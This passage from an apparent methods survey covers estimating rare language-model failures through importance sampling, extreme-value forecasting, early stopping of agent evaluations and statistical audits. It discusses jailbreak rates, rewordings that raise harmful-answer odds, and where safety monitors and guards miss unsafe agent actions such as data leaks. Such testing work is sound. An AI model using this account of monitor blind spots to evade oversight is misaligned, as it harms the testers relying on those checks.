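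The models in Berrada and colleagues' experiments got between 4% and 89% of items wrong, so even at the lowest rate, a random sample of 400 would contain about 16 errors. Weighting helps much more when failures are rare, but that is also when missing a failure can ruin the estimate.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

A language model can fail on a prompt once in 100,000 attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate such probabilities. The researchers sample answers from a proposal model, an altered copy of the model under test that gives harmful answers more often. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered copy. They also blend the copy with the original so that any answer the original could give can still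 be sampled.

The experiments on harmful answers used the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Estimates from 1,000 of the proposal model's answers generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Across all the experiments, including those on sycophancy and made-up facts, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling.

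That comparison can't check the smallest estimates. If a request has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, there is a 90% chance that 10,000 ordinary answers will contain no failure. Angell and colleagues left such requests out of the comparison. Some of their estimates are far smaller, including one of five in a trillion. Every estimate also depends on a judge model's verdicts.

An accurate estimate for one wording of a request may be a poor guide to the failure rate for another. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request, Phi-4's estimated failure probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

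### Why long answers are difficult to weight

A model generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the answer's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If the altered copy is 5% less likely than the original to choose each token of a certain 200-token harmful answer, that answer's weight is 1/0.95²⁰⁰, or about 28,500, and the copy may hardly ever produce it even if it produces plenty of other harmful answers.

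Yang and colleagues separate this problem from the rarity of failures. If the true failure probability is μ and the tester collects N answers, the variance of the estimate is

(μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here r is the share of the proposal model's answers that are failures, and D measures how unevenly that model raises the probabilities of different failures. D is zero if the model raises every failure's probability by the same factor.

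If μ is one in a million, ordinary sampling needs about 100 million answers for a typical error of 10%. Sampling from a proposal model that fails half the time needs only 100 answers if D is zero, but about 20,000 if D is 100. A tester can observe r directly, but an estimate of D from a limited sample is least reliable when the proposal model rarely produces some failures, because the answers missing from the sample contribute most to D.

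Yang and colleagues tested their method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, about 95% of estimates based on 128 answers from a trained proposal model were within a factor of 16 of the truth. That accuracy is impressive for so few answers, but the test used GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, and simple events such as whether a given token appears.

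Importance sampling can also fail when a tester searches over prompts instead of answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for the rarest target events, the method often finds no prompt that triggers the event, so the estimate is zero.

### Reaching rare failures in stages

Another approach is to work towards a rare failure through a chain of less rare events. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) do this within an answer in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They sample only from the original model, and use its internal activity to keep shifting effort towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in failure.

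An outside tester usually can't see a model's internal activity or its token probabilities. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only prompts and answers. They use subset simulation, a method from structural engineering, to estimate how often a model writes an extremely long answer:

1. Run 1,000 random prompts and record the length of each answer.
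2. Set a threshold that the longest 10% of answers reach, and keep the 100 prompts that produced them.
3. Make small changes to these prompts until there are 1,000 prompts in the set again. If a changed prompt's answer falls below the threshold, reject the change and count the previous prompt again.
4. Raise the threshold to the top 10% of the new set, and repeat until at least 10% of the answers reach the target length.

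Each completed stage multiplies the probability by 0.1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About 335 of the 1,000 prompts in the last set led to answers of 20,000 tokens or more, so the estimate was

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335.

At the medium setting, the probability of reaching 6,000 tokens was 0.000233. Each estimate took 3,700 runs. The same number of runs on random prompts at the high setting would have produced about one answer of 20,000 tokens on average, with a 29% chance of producing none.

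Eshra and colleagues create each prompt by converting random numbers into 40 tokens using a second language model, so their results don't estimate how often Claude rambles in ordinary use. They call this second model a surrogate, but it only determines which prompts the tester draws and doesn't predict outcomes. Changing the surrogate changes the quantity being measured. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B reached 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts when it served as its own surrogate, and on 0.93% when a small Qwen model did.

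The method also depends on fairly long answers to lead it to very long ones, so it could easily miss a prompt that triggers an endless answer if all similar prompts get short ones. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts related methods from statistical physics. Yang and colleagues tested its approach, which changes a text in small steps, on events with known probabilities. It never reached events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

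### Learning what counts as a near miss

Unlike answer length, a verdict of "harmful" or "safe" provides no natural scale, so *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns one from data. It computes a score from the internal activity of Llama Guard, a model that judges whether conversations are safe. The score is meant to rise as a conversation gets closer to a successful jailbreak (an attempt to get around a model's safety training).

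In the jailbreak experiments, the stages lead to a high score and not to the jailbreak itself. Wang and colleagues correct for the difference with precision and recall measured on labelled examples:

P(jailbreak) = P(high score) × precision / recall.

The first section's surrogate flags 5% of tests with a precision of 16% and a recall of 80%, so the estimate is 0.05 × 0.16/0.80 = 1%, which is the true failure rate. The estimate is correct only if recall is measured across every kind of failure. In the later example with 100,000 tests, the surrogate caught 95% of familiar failures and 78% of all failures. A tester who had labelled examples of only the familiar kind would use 95% and estimate 82 failures instead of 100.

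SCARCE was accurate in a test where the true failure rate was known. Wang and colleagues made small random changes to images of handwritten digits and estimated how often a classifier would mislabel them. The true rate was 0.40%, and every version of SCARCE they compared came within about 0.001 percentage points of it. A standard version of subset simulation gave 0.96%.

The jailbreak results are harder to judge. SCARCE's estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The failures also weren't rare in the data, where attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time. Wang and colleagues made failures rare by assuming that as few as one user in 1,000 is an attacker and that nobody else triggers a jailbreak.

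Reusing the old precision and recall for a different style of attack gave an error of about 42%. Measuring both again on the new attack reduced the error to 2.93%, but this requires labelled examples, which a tester won't have for an attack nobody has seen.

SCARCE also guarantees that large overestimates are unlikely. For any δ between 0 and 1, the chance that the estimate is at least 1/δ times the true probability is no more than δ. With δ = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that the estimate is at least 20 times the true probability. The guarantee does not limit underestimates, which are more dangerous in a safety evaluation.

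### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A model in use may receive millions of times as many queries as a tester can try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate a failure probability p for each tested query, then extrapolate from the highest ones to the worst query in a much larger set. They first convert each probability to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

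Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest scores follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, in which the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls along a straight line:

ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

The worst of n queries should have roughly the score that a share 1/n of queries exceed. Setting the share to 1/n gives

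ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a,

and converting back gives a failure probability of e^(−e^(−ψ(n))). Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores among the tested queries.

In practice, if the worst query's failure probability is 10^(−k), each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies k by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries fails once in a million attempts and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 10,000. Then k has gone from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds, and the forecast continues like this:

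| Queries | k | Failure probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues tested this on four Claude models with generated queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without having the model write thousands of answers. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

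The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

Some of the misses were very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were off by no more than one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of roughly 3,000.

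A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku used complete answers instead of one fixed sentence. The forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. This was an easier test because the failures were common enough to show up in 100 to 500 answers per query.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each query gets a single answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

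The chance of at least one failure can be high even if every query is nearly safe. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, it is 63%. Forecasts of this chance for up to 500,000 queries, based on 1,000 tested queries, had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Since the fit uses only the ten highest scores, a tester could save work by not sampling queries unlikely to be among them. Jones and colleagues suggest both this and using importance sampling to measure the probabilities. Angell and colleagues later made forecasts from importance-sampling estimates. Using 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests, they accurately predicted how likely the worst request in a sample from the other 70% was to exceed various levels of risk.

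All these forecasts assume that queries in deployment will resemble the tested ones. Angell and colleagues split a single set of requests at random, and Jones and colleagues drew both their sets from the same source. Neither experiment shows what happens when attackers change their methods or people start using a model for something new.

A forecast can fail even without such a change. Suppose one query in 50,000 triggers an unfamiliar failure half the time, while the rest follow the pattern in the table. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including one of these rare queries, so the ten highest scores will almost always come from the familiar pattern. The forecast would then be that the worst of 90,000 queries has a failure probability of about 1.5%, but there is an 83% chance that its actual failure probability is at least 50%.

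## Can expensive agent evaluations be skipped or stopped early?

An agent may take dozens of steps on one task, so a tester can save money by stopping a run once the outcome seems clear. Shi and colleagues built a surrogate for this, also called EarlyEval, which predicts the outcome from the steps taken so far. Unlike a surrogate that reads only the test, it needs part of an execution.

In one of their examples, a coding agent had to fix a function that returned file paths with backslashes instead of forward slashes. The agent made the correct one-line change at step 23, then spent another 22 steps testing it. Stopping at step 23 would have given the same result at about half the cost. Some failures can also be spotted early, such as when an agent keeps retrying the same edit and getting the same error.

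### How EarlyEval decides when to stop

After each step, EarlyEval turns the run so far into about 500 numbers. Of these, 115 describe the agent's behaviour, such as how many files it has read, when it first ran a test and whether it is repeating itself. Another 320 summarise the wording of the task, the agent's actions and the responses it got. If the benchmark includes a reference solution, 82 more describe that solution and how much the agent's work overlaps with it.

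Two classifiers made of decision trees use these numbers, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. Shi and colleagues trained them on finished runs by other agents on the same benchmark. They cut each run off after every step and labelled each partial run with the full run's outcome, so a 30-step run gives about 30 examples. Examples from longer runs get less weight, so that every run counts equally.

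The classifiers' raw scores aren't reliable probabilities. To correct them, Shi and colleagues take a raw score s and calculate

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(aL + b))), where L = ln(s/(1 − s)).

EarlyEval fits a and b on runs held back from training, so that about 90% of the partial runs with p = 0.9 should end as predicted. It stops a run when either classifier's p reaches a threshold, such as 0.95, and records the prediction as the result. Otherwise, the run continues to the end.

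The tests used more than 21,000 recorded runs on SWE-bench Verified, TerminalBench (89 command-line tasks) and Toolathlon (108 tasks that require many different software tools). Shi and colleagues always tested the classifiers on an agent whose runs were not in the training data. For TerminalBench, they also removed every training run that used the same model as the tested agent, or every run that used the same harness.

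| Benchmark | Runs stopped early | Predictions correct | Steps saved | Average change in an agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 34.8% | 95.0% | 26.0% | 1.1 points |
| TerminalBench, unseen model | 19.3% | 89.4% | 24.6% | 2.0 points |
| TerminalBench, unseen harness | 11.2% | 91.8% | 12.7% | 0.9 points |
| Toolathlon | 27.6% | 96.6% | 23.0% | 0.9 points |

The last three rows use only the failure classifier, because the success classifier worked well only on SWE-bench Verified. On Toolathlon, the success classifier almost never reached its threshold. The agents' ranking hardly changed on any benchmark. A lower threshold saves more steps but distorts the scores more. With a threshold of 0.75 on SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval saved 63.4% of steps and changed scores by 4.1 points on average.

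### A small error in the score can hide every safety failure

On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stops about 102 runs early as predicted successes and 72 as predicted failures. About six of the predicted successes and two of the predicted failures are wrong. These errors partly cancel, so the agent's score rises by about four tasks, or 0.8 points. For a developer who wants to know whether a new version is better than the last one, saving a quarter of the steps is worth this small error.

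Suppose an email assistant would leak private messages in ten of 10,000 test runs. A monitor stops 3,500 runs early as safe, including all ten that would leak. The monitor is still right about 99.7% of the runs it stops, a higher accuracy than EarlyEval reached on any benchmark. The measured failure rate falls by only 0.1 percentage points, from 0.1% to zero.

With a threshold of 0.95, EarlyEval's rule would also stop nearly every run at the start. Since 99.9% of the runs are safe, a well-calibrated classifier would give the average run a 0.999 chance of being safe before it had taken a step.

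Shi and colleagues recommend EarlyEval for repeated comparisons during development rather than for this kind of use. They say published scores should still come from complete runs.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

A predictor can do well on a benchmark by recognising hard tasks, even if it can't tell whether a particular run is going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two real tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The same agent tried each task ten times, and solved the easy one nine times and the hard one once. A predictor could ignore the runs and still do well on these 20 attempts by giving every attempt at the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task 0.9.

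Ten runs failed and ten succeeded, which gives the AUROC 100 pairs to compare:

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Which run has the higher failure score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 81 | The failed run |
| Same task as the successful run | Same task as the failed run | 18 | Neither |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 | The successful run |

Ties count half, so the pooled AUROC, which mixes runs of different tasks, is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. The within-task AUROC, which uses only the 18 pairs from the same task, is exactly 0.5.

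In a full benchmark, pairs from the same task are a much smaller share of the total. If w is that share, then

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × AUROC for all other pairs.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that w was about 0.0007 with 500 tasks and ten attempts at each. Improving the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to 1 would therefore raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004 if nothing else changed.

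Task difficulty is also fairly easy to predict. *Agent psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) estimates a coding task's difficulty and an agent's ability from features of each, without running the agent on the task. Its predictor had a pooled AUROC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified tasks it hadn't trained on, and 0.786 when the problem statement was its only information about the task. Many systems that read the agent's actions report AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94, so most of their apparent predictive skill could come from information about the task rather than the agent's actions.

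Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained several predictors on large collections of repeated runs. On 80,036 coding runs by three Llama models, a predictor that read the first five turns had a pooled AUROC of 0.69 but a within-task AUROC of only 0.54. The within-task AUROC was 0.65 after 20 turns. On 67,074 runs by a larger Qwen model, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from two turns to 20.

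They also tested EarlyEval's features on the Qwen runs, using tasks that were new to the classifiers. The pooled AUROC reached 0.72 before the agent had done anything and 0.77 by the end of the run. Within tasks, the AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.52 during the first five steps and still below 0.58 at the end.

This doesn't invalidate EarlyEval's savings. If nearly every agent fails a task, predicting that the next agent will fail it too is a reasonable way to estimate that agent's score. But the prediction is least useful for an agent that differs from the others. In each of the four tests in the table, EarlyEval's estimates for the three best agents were lower, relative to their true scores, than its estimates for the average agent. On SWE-bench Verified, it underestimated the top three by 0.7 points on average and overestimated the whole group by 0.8. Any noisy predictor tends to pull scores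 towards the middle, so this may not be due to task difficulty alone.

The distinction matters most to a safety tester when an agent usually passes a scenario but occasionally fails it. Suppose an agent runs one scenario 1,000 times and leaks data once. A predictor given only the scenario assigns all 1,000 runs the same score. A predictor with a within-task AUROC of 0.55 would, on average, rate about 450 of the safe runs as riskier than the one that leaks.

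Early prediction also seems to get harder as agents improve. Among 17 models on another benchmark, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model but only 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models differed in other ways too, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues treat this as a correlation.

They then replayed recorded runs to see whether stopping bad ones would let an agent solve more tasks on a fixed budget. Stopping runs helped only when the within-task AUROC at five turns reached a minimum that varied from 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. Choosing tasks by estimated difficulty worked much better. On one set of runs with a tight budget, the agent solved 162 tasks this way, compared with 53 when it took the tasks in turn. A tester can therefore use predictions of difficulty to decide which tasks to run, even when predictions about individual runs are too weak to use.

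### Do a model's internal activations reveal failure earlier?

A model's behaviour may contain little evidence of the outcome at the start of a run, but its internal activations could contain more. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, on the activations at the end of each round of interaction. They tested three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on a crafting game called TextCraft and a simulated online shop called WebShop. On TextCraft, the AUROC after the first round was 0.86 for one model and 0.81 for another. On WebShop, it rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third for one model, but stayed close to chance in the first two rounds for another.

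They ran these probes after each of the first six rounds and stopped a run once its failure score reached the threshold. Each additional check can stop more runs that would have succeeded. If two checks each let through 98% of successful runs, together they let through 98% when they stop the same runs, but only 96% when they stop different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore tried 46,656 combinations of settings on held-back tasks. They kept the combination that saved the most while letting at least a chosen share of successful runs, plus a safety margin of two percentage points, finish.

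When they aimed to let 90% of successful runs finish, the method cut the amount of generated text by 25% to 60%, depending on the model and task. At 95%, it cut the amount by 14% to 45%. The method, which they call "recall-controlled", controls the share of successful runs it keeps but doesn't guarantee what share of failures it catches.

A safety tester would instead need to protect harmful runs from being stopped early. Ruan and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing that 99% of the protected runs finish takes at least 299 examples of such runs. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, collecting that many would take about 299,000 complete runs.

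Results from longer tasks are much less encouraging. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to state their confidence after every step of a web search for answers to difficult questions. They also measured uncertainty from the probabilities the models gave to each word. Stated confidence at the end of a run predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.85. No measure exceeded 0.60 halfway through a run, and none reached 0.70 at 90% of the way.

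Li and colleagues suggest that this happens because agents often give up one line of search and start another. On BrowseComp, one of the three sets of questions, agents switched at least once in 87% of runs and averaged 8.5 switches per run. Their confidence before the last switch was almost unrelated to whether the final answer was correct, but their confidence after it was more closely related.

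The three studies measured different things:

| | Ruan and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Crafting and shopping, up to 20 rounds | Web research, up to 80 tool calls | Mostly coding |
| Signal | Activations | Stated confidence and word probabilities | Behaviour and activations |
| Runs compared | Across tasks | Across tasks | Same task |
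| Early AUROC | From near 0.5 to 0.86 in the first round | 0.60 or less at halfway | Mostly 0.50 to 0.55 |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from task difficulty. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also trained probes on activations, using two open models on coding tasks, and the average within-task AUROC was 0.51, barely above chance. The same activations identified which software project the agent was working on almost perfectly, so a probe could learn which projects are difficult. Ruan and colleagues tested each probe only on tasks that were not in its training data, but a probe can still learn what difficult tasks have in common. They ran each TextCraft task eight times, enough to calculate a within-task figure, but they report only pooled figures.

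A training experiment supports the same explanation. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to state how likely it was to complete household tasks in a text game. The pooled AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The within-task AUROC did not clearly improve, so the agent had mainly learned which tasks it would fail. In a second game, the within-task AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.07, a slight improvement in telling good attempts from bad ones.

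Task difficulty can't explain why Li and colleagues found so little, because they also compared runs across tasks. The type of task accounts for some of the difference. When they repeated the test on TerminalBench, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through. Terminal commands change files, so an agent can't drop an approach as easily as it can abandon a web search. The choice of signal may also matter, since Ruan and colleagues found that activations predicted failure better than behaviour did. Li and colleagues also tested models with at least 27 billion parameters, which may be harder to predict than smaller ones. Running the same probes on small and large models over the same long tasks would help separate these explanations.

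### Unsafe actions in successful runs

All these predictors estimate whether an agent will fail at its task, but an agent can complete a task and still do harm. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested GPT-5.6-Terra on simulated household tasks. It completed 97.5% of them, but the safety checks confirmed safe completion in only 27.5%. A classifier trained to predict completion could be almost perfectly accurate on these tasks and give no warning of the unsafe runs.

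Stopping early makes this worse, because the agent may cause harm after the task's outcome is clear. In the file-path example, EarlyEval would stop the run at step 23. If the agent had deleted someone's files at step 30, the tester would have recorded a success and missed the deletion.

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) predicts unsafe actions directly. It tracks the most sensitive data an agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone, and uses these to assign one of five risk levels. The highest level is a violation, such as sending out data after reading confidential files. It estimates the probability of each move between levels in a single step from how often agents make that move, and puts these probabilities in a matrix, P. Raising P to the power h gives the chance of reaching a violation within h steps. Each of four kinds of task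 has its own matrix.

On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps ahead, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe runs. But the kind of task predicts violations almost as well:

| Kind of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Fixing code | 67 | 2 |

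A rule that flags every run of the first two kinds, regardless of what the agent does, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The monitor's results therefore don't show that it can distinguish a dangerous run from a safe run of the same kind. The labels are also crude, because the system detects that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the email contained any of it.

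Zhao and colleagues tested a more flexible approach, in which a language model predicts the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. They checked seven such models against recorded runs. The models often had fairly high accuracy but still missed many of the risky actions. Several missed far more when they had to predict risks beyond the current action.

Using these predictions to block actions made some agents safer. For Qwen3.5-27B on office-style computer tasks, a safety score out of 100 rose from 76.8 to 85.1. But when Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanations in the predictions with irrelevant text, the score rose even higher, to 88.6, and the agent completed less of its work. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from interrupting the agent, regardless of the prediction's content. Across the four agents tested, checking every action on these tasks used 6.3 times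 as many tokens as running the agent alone, so it would make an evaluation more expensive.

Other guards read the run while it is in progress. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured the share of attacks that succeeded when their guard read different amounts of each run. The average over three benchmarks was 28% when it read the first quarter, 17.5% when it read the first half and 7.2% when it read the whole run. The guard in *PROACT-Agent* (2026) checks the run before each new call to the model, and it reduced the success rate of planted instructions on one benchmark from 20.8% to 0.4%. This guard can't undo a tool call that has already happened, which is a serious limitation in real use but less of a problem in a simulated test, where the harm isn't real.

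It is fairly safe to stop a run after harm has occurred, since later steps can't undo the failure. The tester loses only the chance to see a second, different failure. But if one run in 1,000 is harmful, this saves less than 0.1% of the runs' steps. Nearly all the possible savings come from stopping runs that look safe, which requires a monitor to predict that none of the remaining steps will do harm. The results from Zhao, Xiong and their colleagues suggest that current monitors are weakest at this prediction.

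## How many of the skipped tests must be run anyway?

Suppose a surrogate scores a million tests and the tester skips 900,000 of them. To learn how many of those would have failed, the tester has to run some of them. Running a random sample of the skipped tests for this purpose is called an audit. FuzzGuard did this with about 5% of each batch.

If 30,000 audited tests all pass, the rule of three puts the failure rate among the skipped tests below 3/30,000, or 0.01%. That still allows about 90 missed failures among the 900,000 skipped tests. The bound doesn't depend on how good the surrogate is, so even a perfect one would need 30,000 passing audits to support the same claim.

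The minimum recall an audit can establish depends on how many failures triage found. If the flagged tests contained 800 failures and the skipped tests contain at most 90, recall is at least 800/(800 + 90), or about 90%. If the flagged tests contained only 10, the same clean audit guarantees a recall of only 10%. The safer the system, the more skipped tests a tester must audit to show that triage caught most of its failures.

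Ruling out a handful of failures among the skipped tests requires running far more of them than bounding their failure rate does. If K of the skipped tests would fail and the tester runs a random share a of them, the chance of finding no failures is about (1 − a)^K. The same formula gives the chance of missing a single failure mode that K of the skipped tests would expose.

| Failures in the pile, or in one mode | Chance that a 5% audit finds at least one | Share to run for a 95% chance | Tests to run |
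|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% | 855,000 |
| 5 | 23% | 45% | 406,000 |
| 10 | 40% | 26% | 233,000 |
| 60 | 95% | 4.9% | 44,000 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 0.3% | 2,700 |

To be 95% sure of catching a single failure among the skipped tests, the tester must run 95% of them, which eliminates nearly all the savings from triage.

The number of failure modes an audit misses also depends on how the failures are spread among them, even at the same failure rate. If 100 failures all belong to one mode, running a random 5% of the skipped tests has a 99% chance of finding that mode. If they belong to 100 different modes, the same audit finds about five and misses about 95. Finding several modes only once each therefore suggests that many more remain undiscovered.

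These figures hold only if a failing test fails every time. If the one remaining failure occurs in only 10% of runs, running every skipped test once has a 10% chance of revealing it. Raising that chance to 95% would take 29 runs of every test, or 26 million executions.

### Auditing until the result is clean

Lawyers face the same problem when a case involves too many documents to read. A classifier ranks the documents, people read from the top of the list, and someone has to decide when to stop. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in this field on samples of 2,399 unread documents. A sample of that size estimates the share of relevant documents to within two percentage points. For 900,000 skipped tests, two percentage points is 18,000 failures. If the sample contains no failures, the bound is tighter but still allows about 1,100 failures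 among the skipped tests.

Some legal teams audit a sample of the unread documents and stop if it contains nothing relevant. Otherwise they add the sample to the training data, keep reading and audit again later. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) explain in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that this breaks the statistical guarantee, because the process is more likely to stop when a sample happens to contain a smaller share of relevant documents than the unread set as a whole.

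Suppose the skipped tests include about 90 failures and retraining the surrogate after each audit doesn't help. Each audit of 30,000 tests has about a 5% chance of finding no failures, so a tester who runs ten audits has nearly a 40% chance that at least one finds none. A tester who plans for up to ten audits can correct for this by holding each one to 99.5% confidence. The bound then becomes 5.3/n instead of 3/n, so showing that at most 90 failures were missed requires 53,000 tests with no failures.

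### Auditing unusual tests more heavily

Failures that a surrogate misses are often unlike its training data, so it makes sense to audit unusual tests at a higher rate. Suppose a tester can run 45,000 audits on 900,000 skipped tests, and counts the 90,000 farthest from any training example as unusual. The tester could audit 5% of all the skipped tests, or audit 36,000 of the unusual ones and 9,000 of the other 810,000.

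| | 5% of all skipped tests | 40% of unusual tests, 1.1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a mode of five unusual tests | 23% | 92% |
| Chance of finding a mode of five ordinary-looking tests | 23% | 5% |
| Chance of finding a mode of 60 ordinary-looking tests | 95% | 49% |
| Missed failures that a clean audit still allows | About 60 | About 270 |

The second plan finds more failures on average if unusual tests, which make up 10% of the pile, contain more than 10% of its failures. The tester has to weight any failures found to estimate the total, as in importance sampling. But if unusual tests don't contain more than 10% of the failures, a clean result is much weaker evidence that the pile has few failures. Using half the audits on a random sample of the whole pile limits this risk, since that half alone keeps the bound at about 120.

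The plan also needs a distance measure that identifies the dangerous tests. An image with a width of zero differs in one field from thousands of files that pass, so it would look ordinary under most measures.

Ma and Zhao tested whether surrogates that led to bad choices could be identified by how far the candidates they ranked highest were from their training data. This distance worked well for linear surrogates, with an AUROC of 0.97. For boosted decision trees the AUROC was 0.35, which is worse than guessing, although only seven of those 60 surrogates were bad.

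### Choosing a cut-off that guarantees recall

Instead of picking a cut-off and then auditing it, a tester can use known failures to choose a cut-off that achieves a target recall. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a general method. For triage, it works like this:

1. Collect n known failures that the surrogate didn't train on.
2. Score each one with the surrogate.
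3. Choose the highest cut-off for which (known failures below the cut-off + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than α, the miss rate that the tester will accept.
4. Run every test that scores at or above the cut-off.

With 99 known failures and a target miss rate of 5%, the cut-off can miss four of them, because (4 + 1)/100 is 5%, so it is set at the fifth-lowest score. However the surrogate works, a new failure from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The surrogate misses it only if it lands in the lowest five, which has a 5% chance of happening.

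In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to find growths in images of the gut, with a target of missing 10% of each growth's pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the method missed an average of 9.87%.

The guarantee is an average over many possible sets of known failures, so a tester with one set can miss more failures than the target allows. With 19 known failures and a 5% target, the cut-off is the lowest score among them. This cut-off has a 14% chance of missing more than 10% of future failures.

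Lewis and colleagues give a stricter rule, which reaches the target recall with 95% confidence. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a related method for limiting the miss rate of a classifier with high probability. The stricter guarantee takes about three times as many known failures:

| Target recall | Known failures needed for the average guarantee | Known failures needed for 95% confidence |
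|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 14 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 2,995 |

These are minimums, and at the minimum the cut-off must catch every known failure. A single failure with an unusually low score can then force the tester to run most of the tests. In one set of document reviews, Lewis and colleagues found that the most expensive of 100 runs with 14 known documents cost 14 times as much as the most expensive with 30.

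The known failures must also be a random sample of all failures. If one test in 1,000 fails, collecting 59 failures requires running about 59,000 randomly chosen tests. Failures that the surrogate flagged can't be used instead, because they all have high scores. Even with a guaranteed recall of 95%, the surrogate could miss every example of a failure mode that makes up 5% of failures.

### A guarantee tested on unfamiliar hazards

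*CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) applies conformal risk control to the safety screening done by companies that make DNA to order, which check whether a requested sequence could produce something dangerous. Hasan took 200 toxins and 400 harmless proteins from a public database, then held out one biological family of toxins at a time to test whether the screen would catch that family.

The first screen scored each protein by its similarity to known toxins. This score barely separated an unfamiliar family of toxins from harmless proteins, so the only cut-off that met the recall target flagged every protein. Even a useless surrogate can therefore have a recall guarantee, but triage then saves no test runs.

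A better screen combined the judgments of five language models with a measure of how closely each protein's description resembled those of known toxins. It caught all 138 held-out toxins and flagged no harmless proteins. But the models read a curated description of what each protein does, and Hasan didn't test deceptive descriptions.

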